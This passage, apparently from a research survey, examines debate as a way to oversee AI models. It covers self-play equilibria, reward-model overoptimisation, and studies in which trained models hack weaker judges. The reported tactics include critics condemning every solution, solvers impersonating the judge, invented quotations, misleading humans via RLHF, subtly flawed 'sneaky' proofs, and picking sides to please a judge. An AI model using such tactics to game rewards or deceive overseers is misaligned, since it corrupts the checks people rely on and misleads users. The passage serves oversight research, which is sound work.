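None of these results shows that self-play will find the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guaranteed it would, but they were hopeful because self-play had succeeded in games such as Go. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should focus on what models can learn, since a proof that debate could certify an answer does not provide a way to train the debaters.

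The bad equilibrium in the first invented game is easy to reach. The pattern earns a debater more reward whatever the opponent does, so any training method that makes higher-reward behaviour more common moves both debaters towards it, provided they try it occasionally. In self-play, where the same weights play both debaters, a model that learns a trick while defending wrong answers can also use it to defend right ones.

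The good equilibrium in the second game is more fragile. Once nobody uses the pattern, a debater that stops exposing it loses only two points. Irving and colleagues describe how this could lead to a cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies because they no longer see any, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a mix of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this.

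A small change to the invented game removes the stable outcome altogether. Suppose that warning about a trick the opponent never used makes a debater look unfair to the judge. If A presents plain evidence and B issues the warning, A's chance is now 0.90 instead of 0.76. In the opposite case it is 0.65 instead of 0.80. Everything else stays as before. If A and B now take turns switching to their best reply, they go round in a circle:

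| A / B | Chance that the model rules for A |
|---|---|
| E / X | 0.90 |
| E / Q | 0.30 |
| X / Q | 0.85 |
| X / E | 0.65 |
| Q / E | 0.95 |
| Q / X | 0.20 |

From the last row, A returns to plain evidence and the cycle begins again. In the game's only equilibrium, both debaters choose at random. A would use the pattern in about 14 percent of debates and B in about 21 percent, and the judge would rule for A 72 percent of the time. Gradual training may not follow the six steps exactly, but a developer who tested the judge only once could find it nearly always right or usually wrong, depending on the timing.

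The equilibrium in prover-estimator debate also differs from the setup of ordinary self-play, which usually updates both sides together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply. Their proof constructs Bob by repeatedly playing a fixed Alice against herself, which would not work if she kept changing.

Training runs also stop long before either debater plays perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to equilibrium would miss some arguments but would not deliberately mislead, though they acknowledged that this was far from a solid argument. Stopping early may even help with a flawed judge, if the debaters have learned to use evidence but not yet how to exploit the judge's flaw. How long that period lasts depends on how easily they find the judge's weaknesses, which can't be determined from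 the payoffs alone.

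## How trained debaters exploit a judge model

As debaters train, they increasingly use whatever has persuaded the judge before, so judging errors that were rare at the start can become common.

### How selection finds rare errors

Suppose that 2 percent of a debater's speeches fool the judge model but would not fool a person. If the debater writes N versions of a speech independently, the chance that at least one of them fools the model is

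1 − 0.98ᴺ

Suppose each speech a debater generates has a 2 percent chance of exploiting a flaw in the judge model, and the judge scores such speeches above all ordinary ones. A debater that presents its highest-scoring version will then use one of these speeches in 28 percent of debates if it generates 16 versions, and in 73 percent if it generates 64. A developer who reads 20 unselected speeches has only a 33 percent chance of seeing one.

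When both debaters select this way and each gives one speech, both use a misleading speech in 53 percent of debates and neither does in 8 percent. In the remaining 40 percent only one debater does, and that debater can win whether or not its answer is correct.

Reinforcement learning is better than best-of-N sampling at spreading very rare tricks. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds that a debater uses a trick by 1.1. A trick that starts in 2 percent of speeches reaches half of them after 41 steps, and one that starts in 0.1 percent takes 73 steps. Best-of-N sampling would need 35 versions of each speech for an even chance of including the first trick, and 693 for the second. But training can reward a trick only after a debater happens to produce it.

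### What reward models showed first

Researchers first measured this problem in reward models, which score single answers instead of debates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against these. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the scores from the smaller reward models kept rising.

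They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's output has moved from its starting point. Best-of-N sampling has a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.2 for 64 versions. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first expression peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, so going twice as far as the best stopping point loses everything gained. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-N formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they extended the test to 60,000.

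Larger reward models and more training data both led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on even fewer transcripts, but it could already judge debates fairly well. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A six-billion-parameter model overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

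Random noise in the reward would not explain the fall. If the reward is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any apparent gain that is real is

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of each gain is real, so the gold score would still have risen. It fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors had some other structure.

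They did not find a simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If people, or a gold model, have compared M pairs of answers, the true gain from optimisation is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation has no more information about quality to use. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by about 2.3, which is also roughly what best-of-N uses when N grows tenfold. The gain that the researchers prove achievable grows more slowly, and by that measure ten times the data supports only about three times as many samples.

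The rule explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. But the theory behind it assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A prompted judge model has no comparisons and relies on what it learned in general training, so the rule does not give a safe limit for it.

Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

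### A critic that condemned every solution

In 2026, researchers observed judge hacking during debate training. They had two copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, debate solutions to competition mathematics problems. The proposer wrote a solution and the critic responded to it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic took the last turn. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model whose weights stayed fixed, judged whether the solution was valid. For comparison, the researchers trained one model by consultancy and another by rewarding correct answers directly.

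The proposers' accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than consultancy and worse than direct rewards for correct answers. But in the longer game, judge accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language, and to agree with the solution in its first turn before attacking it in its last.

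The rules encouraged both habits. The critic was rewarded when the judge rejected a solution, so it could win against a correct solution only by misleading the judge. It also had the last word, so the proposer could not reply to its final attack. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) measured this advantage in debaters that had not been trained to debate. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of debaters.

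A judge that knew the critic's habits would have ignored these attacks. By Bayes' rule, a critique should multiply the odds that the solution is right by

P(critique | right) / P(critique | wrong)

When a critic condemns right and wrong solutions in the same way, this ratio is 1 and the critique should not change the odds. But the frozen judge evaluated each debate separately, so it could not learn that the critic condemned every solution.

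The proposer could still improve because its training depended on differences between rewards. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks halve both rates. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but it still accepts 40 percent of them, compared with 20 percent of wrong ones.

The researchers also ran the experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge. It classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the proposers trained with it ended up about equally accurate regardless of the training method. The critic learned the same strategy, but this judge's rejections of correct solutions rose more slowly and by a smaller amount.

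These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts. They also did not ask people to judge the debates, so it's unclear whether the harsh critiques would have swayed people too. Kenton and colleagues likewise warn that debate training can lead the critic to hack the judge unless the players are constrained.

### The judge's ability or its distance from the debaters

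Qwen3-30B may have taken longer to exploit because it was a better judge, or because it was as capable as the debaters. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using single models without opponents. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters attempted school mathematics problems, and a frozen judge with no answer key rewarded them for solutions it considered correct. Wang paired eight judges with the two models in 12 combinations.

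Wang measured judging ability by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The fooled fraction measures how much worse the judge becomes:

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts later. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows seven of the combinations.

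| Judge | Model in training | Judge AUC at start | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 192 (estimate) | 0.37 | 33 → 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 44 | 0.67 | 33 → 30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 25 | 0.85 | 33 → 21 |
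| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 | 61 → 61 |

In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge that was further ahead of the model being trained did not take longer to fool. In the first, the 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B model than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, by both size and measured skill, but it was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. The second comparison gave the same result.

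Judges with a higher AUC had a lower final fooled fraction (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The fooled fraction's correlation with the gap was −0.30, which could be due to chance. Speed was not clearly correlated with either AUC or the gap, and 12 combinations were too few to show which explanation fits better. Only one judge was smaller than the model it rewarded. That judge could solve about as many of the problems as the model and came from a different model family, so the experiment provides little evidence about the weak judges that debate is meant for.

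Wang did not find the clear initial improvement seen in the 2022 experiments. None of the 12 combinations raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four points, even at its best. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers, the 1.5B model gained 5.4 points. The 0.5B model did not clearly improve with either reward, so its lack of progress cannot be due only to the judges.

The answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary mathematics. In one, every step was right except the last addition. In 220 such answers, a language model classified the first error as a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that did not in nearly every combination, so a filter for padding or strange text would have missed them.

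### When wrong rewards do little harm

Other experiments suggest that training can tolerate a good deal of error by the judge. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers then scored the trained models with three stronger judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

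Agreement with these stronger judges did not reliably identify the best judge for training. On the medical questions, gpt-oss-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the 8B model trained with gpt-oss-20B scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained with Grok. Training with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, produced on average 95 percent of the improvement achieved with the best training judge, at about 1 percent of the stronger judges' grading cost.

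Training with some judges made models worse. A 1.7B model trained with the weakest of these judges ended up well below its starting score. Qwen3-8B's performance collapsed when it trained on its own grades, even though it had agreed reasonably well with the stronger judges.

Plesner and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random errors in up to 20 percent of the rewards for programming tasks lowered performance by only about one point. Wang's judges, by contrast, made errors that a model could learn to exploit.

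The two experiments also gave their judges different amounts of help. Plesner and colleagues gave theirs a list of criteria, while Wang's judges had only the problem and a proposed solution. Plesner and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not detect mistakes that the training judge shared with the three stronger ones. They also did not test for judge hacking, and they measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, not on what each model wrote after training. Their results support using weaker judges for this kind of grading, but they do not show that such a judge would withstand a debater trained to win.

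### Exploiting human error

A model trained only against an imitation of human judges can also learn to exploit mistakes that people make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes actual correctness, the rating a person would give and the automatic score used in training. This separates people's errors from errors in imitating their judgments.

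A Llama 2 model was trained to answer questions about QuALITY passages and argue for its answers. The reward model for one version was trained to imitate people's verdicts from the experiments of Khan and colleagues, so it stood in for a human judge scoring one argument at a time. Another version used a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. A third experiment rewarded a programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because people checking programs mostly wrote simple tests themselves.

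People then evaluated outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for each question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program. Training hardly improved correctness, but people approved the outputs from after training more often.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Human evaluations that were wrong (%) | Wrong outputs that people approved (%) |
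|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitation of human verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects more convincing errors rather than a change in their number. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

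When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because the reward was flawed. The time limits probably raised all the error rates, but they applied equally before and after training. The models faced no opponent who could point out invented evidence, so the effect could be smaller in debate.

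Wen and colleagues consider exploiting human error more dangerous than exploiting the automatic score alone. A developer who reads some of the winning speeches can see that they are bad if they fool only the judge model. But speeches that exploit human error may also fool the developer into believing that the debater has improved.

### Errors that judge models share

Testing whether other judge models also accept a model's wrong answers is cheaper than recruiting people, and it shows whether those answers exploit one judge's quirks or a more common weakness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models answer school mathematics problems and trained them on their own verdicts on those answers. The required answer format suppressed the models' reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, a 4B model accepted 94 percent of its own answers, up from 72 percent, while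 its accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

Zhou then had other judges grade the same model's wrong answers. The last column shows the fooled fraction, calculated from the published rates using Wang's formula.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1 → 90.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 → 83.3 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 0.46 |
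| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 0.17 |

All the judges accepted more wrong answers than before, so the model had learned more than the quirks of its own verdicts. But Llama's small increase suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to certain judges. Wang found less transfer. Errors that fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge hardly affected a Llama judge, and those that fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred only partly. Neither study asked people to judge the answers, so we don't know whether people share the weaknesses that these models have in common.

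The difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy has an upper limit. If a is the model's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, the difference is

(1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

which can never exceed 1 − a. When the 4B model could reason in writing, it was right about 84 percent of the time before training, and the difference afterwards was only nine points. A judge's weaknesses therefore do the most damage on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

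Zhou also found that the judge was often capable of catching these errors. It still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when instructed to solve the problem again and compare, but only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer before considering the proposed one. Seeing the proposed answer first had apparently influenced its calculation.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Debaters that choose their own answers can also adapt those answers to the judge. In their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues first recorded which side each of four models took by itself on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. Before a debate, they described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side that suited the judge, but rarely did so without a description of the judge.

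Expecting an opponent did not have a consistent effect across models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected to argue alone, while GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they expected a debate. The models had this habit without being trained to win these debates, and rewarding them for winning could strengthen it.

Switching would not necessarily have helped the debaters win. The real judge was instructed to be objective and did not have the described personality, and the debaters were more persuasive when they defended their original views. However, when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it tended to rate arguments against a model's original view as clearer and more relevant.

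The judge had strong leanings. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters and speaking orders, and on average about 85 percent of its rulings on a question favoured the same side. Some of those sides may have been easier to defend, and none of the questions had a correct answer. But if a judge rules this consistently, a debater in training can raise its chance of winning before it makes any argument, by learning which answers the judge prefers.

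## How far an opposing debater limits the exploitation

When a debater gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors, its opponent can win that reward back by pointing out the errors. But the opponent can exploit the judge too, and a false accusation earns as much reward as a true one if the judge believes it.

Suppose that a judge with no critic to listen to accepts a share t of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones. Being right then raises a solver's chance of acceptance by t − f. Now a critic joins. It talks the judge out of a share e of the wrong solutions that the judge would have accepted, and a share b of the correct ones. Being right is now worth

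t(1 − b) − f(1 − e)

The critic helps only if f × e is larger than t × b. Suppose a solver has learned to fool a judge, which now accepts 95 percent of correct solutions (t) and 80 percent of wrong ones (f), a gap of 15 percentage points. A critic that exposes half of the accepted wrong solutions (e) and discredits a tenth of the accepted correct ones (b) widens the gap to about 46 points. If the critic learns to discredit half of the accepted correct solutions, the gap shrinks to less than 8 points, even though the critic wins more often than before.

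### Debaters trained on stories the judge has not read

Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to persuade their GPT-4-Turbo judge, which they had fine-tuned on human verdicts. They first taught a small Llama 3 model to debate, using 2,574 speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo. They then used the branching method described earlier to collect pairs of speeches for the same side. Each speech's reward r is the judge's average confidence in that side at the end of the debate.

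Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on such pairs, ignores how much better the preferred speech is. Arnesen and colleagues changed the method to take this into account. For speeches 1 and 2, their target is

P = σ(γ(r₁ − r₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and γ, which they set to 7 for debate, controls how much a difference in reward matters. The model's own preference between the speeches is

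Q = σ(β[log(π(1)/π₀(1)) − log(π(2)/π₀(2))])

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a speech, π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it, and β is 0.5. Apart from a small extra term favouring the better speech, training minimises the log loss with P as the label and Q as the prediction, so Q moves towards P.

If one speech leaves the judge 80 percent confident and the other 60 percent, P is 0.80. The loss is then lowest when the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's is about 16 times its starting value. If the judge's confidence is 61 and 60 percent, the ratio only needs to rise by 15 percent. The ordinary method would treat both pairs alike and raise the better speech's relative probability as far as it could.

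The researchers rewarded the debaters only for persuading the judge and did not update the judge. The debaters became more persuasive with training. On 433 test questions, the starting model won 31 percent of debates against an average version of the debater, and the fully trained model won 67 percent. The judge's accuracy also rose by four percentage points when it heard two copies of the trained model instead of two of the starting model.

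Training consultants by the same method made the judge agree with them about 50 percent of the time, up from 36 percent, but had no detectable effect on the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two stronger forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript, but neither consultant has seen the other's speeches. The table gives judge accuracy in percent, averaged over all stages of training. "Easy" questions are those on which the starting debater preferred the correct answer, and they make up about two thirds of the total.

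| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |

Debate beat single consultancy by nine points, and seven of these came from hearing a case for both answers. At most two came from letting the debaters reply to each other. Even this probably overstates the value of replies, because double consultancy used models that had trained without an opponent. When the researchers trained debaters to give only one speech each, so they could not reply, the judge was just as accurate as with two speeches each.

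In this experiment, the opponent did not help mainly by refuting errors, as predicted in the 2018 proposal. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that its presence during training made low-effort tactics less effective. An unsupported claim may look adequate by itself but weak beside a rival speech full of quotations. Consistent with this explanation, fully trained debaters quoted 96 percent more words from the story than the starting model. Consultants quoted 70 percent fewer, although this fall was barely significant, and 98 percent of the quoted material in the trained consultant's second speech was repeated from its first.

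### Persuading a different judge

A debater could become more persuasive by learning to argue better or by learning what its judge likes. Arnesen and colleagues tried to distinguish these by showing speeches from each stage of training to a second judge, GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned. If the model has learned to argue better, the versions that do well with the first judge should also do well with the second. Progress that came from learning the first judge's quirks should largely disappear with a judge that has different ones.

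The correlation between win rates before the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Much of what the consultants learned therefore seems specific to the judge used to reward them.

Part of the difference may be statistical, because random variation lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow. The debaters' win rates ranged over 36 points and the consultants' over roughly 15. If the measurements were equally noisy in both cases, the narrower range alone would lower the correlation from 0.98 to about 0.9, still far above 0.51. But the consultants' rates may well have been noisier, because each debater's rate drew on matches against every other version.

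A correlation of 0.98 also doesn't measure how much the debaters gained with the second judge, since it could have been the same if every gain with that judge had been half as large. Both judges were OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation, so they may share weaknesses that a debater could exploit. The transfer test makes it unlikely that the debaters were mainly exploiting quirks of the fine-tuned judge, but it can't rule out quirks common to both models or errors that people would make too.

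### Mathematics with a weaker, frozen judge

The judge's only disadvantage in that experiment was not having the story. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also a weaker model than the solver and critic. It decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition.

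The researchers also trained the same model without a critic and, in a separate run, rewarded it directly for correct answers. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without a critic, 74.7 percent with one, and 77.3 percent with direct rewards for correctness. Adding the critic therefore recovered about 45 percent of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correctness.

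Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, but accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps when a critic was present. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that requires stopping training at the right moment is hard to use.

They measured the judge's quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

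MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, TN, FP and FN mean the same as in the macro-F1 formula. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of them and 10 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 85 percent and its MCC is 0.58. If training leads it to accept 74 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 77 percent, but MCC drops to 0.24. In the experiment, MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one.

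The solver that trained alone learned to add remarks to its solutions that read as if the judge or a critic had written them. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. It also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver didn't impersonate anyone late in training, but it still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

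The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had actually skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, but this rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By late training it rarely conceded under any version. In the terms used above, e seems to have stayed high enough, and b low enough, for correct solutions to keep their advantage.

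Kenton and colleagues also matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Both improved at first and appeared to level off by about 40 percent of the run, with no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the published statistics imply. The researchers calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower learning alone may have delayed judge hacking. Training a solver without a critic at the same low rate would show how much of the stability was due to the opponent.

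In the Qwen experiment, by contrast, the critic learned to condemn every solution and the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that their problems were harder for the starting model, so it had more to learn about solving and criticising, but they also restricted the critic.

### Length and bluffing

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its responses grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. A solver that nearly always loses can learn little from the verdicts, since correct and incorrect solutions receive about the same reward.

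The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward for exceeding the limit. All three limits gave similar accuracy. The critic was more aggressive at 150 words, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

This experience led the researchers to warn that judge hacking is probably the default result unless the rules restrict the players. A word limit counters a preference for length that they had already noticed, but it also prevents the critic from explaining subtle errors in full. A weakness that players can exploit within 50 words would need another remedy.

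They then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the question, and writing its accusations in capitals. The real errors it did find were almost all copying mistakes.

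Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge. Its MCC and accuracy held up best in debates with a rebuttal, next best with only a critique, and worst with no critic. With a rebuttal, its accuracy came close to that of the normal judge with only a critique. The normal judge gained nothing from the rebuttal, probably because its verdicts were already holding up. The rebuttals were poorly reasoned and used capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail when it had both sides' arguments.

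The solver sometimes improved despite bad critiques. In another test with the weakened judge, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to steer the judge to the wrong conclusion. The solver soon began giving correct answers anyway, because they were easier to defend, and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge often accepted its claims. MCC was lower than in ordinary debates, but the verdicts must still have favoured correct solutions often enough for training to improve the solver.

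### Whether the critic needs training

Researchers could train the solver against a model that is only prompted to criticise. Because this critic never trains, it cannot learn to exploit the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this option in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) by selecting among finished outputs instead of updating a model.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave its verdict in one word, and the team used the probability of "yes" as the solution's score. If the N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N) by this score, a solver that draws n of them at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best one will choose the solution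 of rank k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18 percent chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent in a random draw. The critic's selection favours the critiques that leave the solution with the lowest score. The team calculated each solution's average score under the critic's choices, then let the solver choose among the solutions by that average. This let them strengthen either side separately.

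The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (formal proofs in the language Lean). On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. With the addition of a critic whose critiques were not selected, selecting solutions raised accuracy instead. Selecting the strongest critiques as well made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Selecting the best rebuttals added almost nothing.

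A follow-up analysis partly explains this. Most of the benefit from extra critiques came from scoring each solution against many critiques and averaging the results, which doesn't require an adversary. Picking the harshest critiques mattered little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

Selection helped on some questions but not others. It helped when the best critiques contained a numerical counterexample that weaker ones had missed. One program used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1) for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. For N = 2 and M = 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique included this case but wrongly gave 6 as the right answer, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being correct. A stronger critique used the same case but gave 4 as the true answer, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

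Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The program is wrong, but the figure of 4 is wrong too. The correct figure is 5, because the first move reaches one end, the second returns to the centre, and reaching the other end from there takes three more moves on average. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a faulty calculation, which it had no room to check in a one-word answer. A critic in training would earn the full reward for this, and also for an equally confident miscalculation against a correct program.

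Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about untrained critics. In their preliminary runs, a solver trained against a critic with fixed weights did about as well as a solver with no critic, or worse. They consider it essential to train the solver and critic together. The two findings may be compatible, because choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions applies far less optimization pressure than a long training run, which gives a solver time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suspects that a stronger critic might help only once the solver has begun to exploit the prompted one. Its estimates were too noisy to rule out small gains from a stronger critic.

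Selection within a single question also misses tricks that work on many questions. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks matter. When they trained on true answers, reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. When they trained with a judge model instead, the gap was small. They infer that skill at convincing or fooling the judge carries over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake across questions.

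Training a critic to recognise errors does not guarantee that it can convince the judge of them. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and rewarded the critic according to the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when its task was to say whether a solution was correct, but made slow progress when it had to bring the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too erratic to reward good arguments reliably, or its initial verdict may have been too hard to change. Either would keep e low even with a critic that recognises the errors.

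### Whether people benefit from training against a small model

None of these three groups asked people to judge the trained models' arguments. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did so in a related set-up, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a GPT-4-family model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it most in its helpful role for correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, rated convincing, and most in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated convincing.

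In each round, the researchers first trained a fresh verifier to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from earlier rounds, with the true answers as labels. They then trained the prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier always saw one solution at a time, with no reply from an opponent. The sneaky role affected the helpful one indirectly, because later verifiers learned from its deceptive examples and both roles shared the same weights.

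Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid, and they could do this reliably for the starting model. When the researchers trained a prover only to give correct answers, it became the most accurate of all, but the contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. The solutions had grown longer, tackled each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable.

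With the two-role game, the contractors judged helpful solutions more quickly and accurately in later rounds than in earlier ones. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's. They were correct much more often than the starting model's, but less often than those of the prover trained only for correctness.

By contrast, the contractors caught fewer of the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were sound apart from one small flaw, such as a phrase the prover had translated into the wrong equation. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, the small verifier was a fair stand-in for hurried people, because errors that were harder for it to detect were also harder for them. A prover that learned to fool such a verifier would then fool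 people as well.

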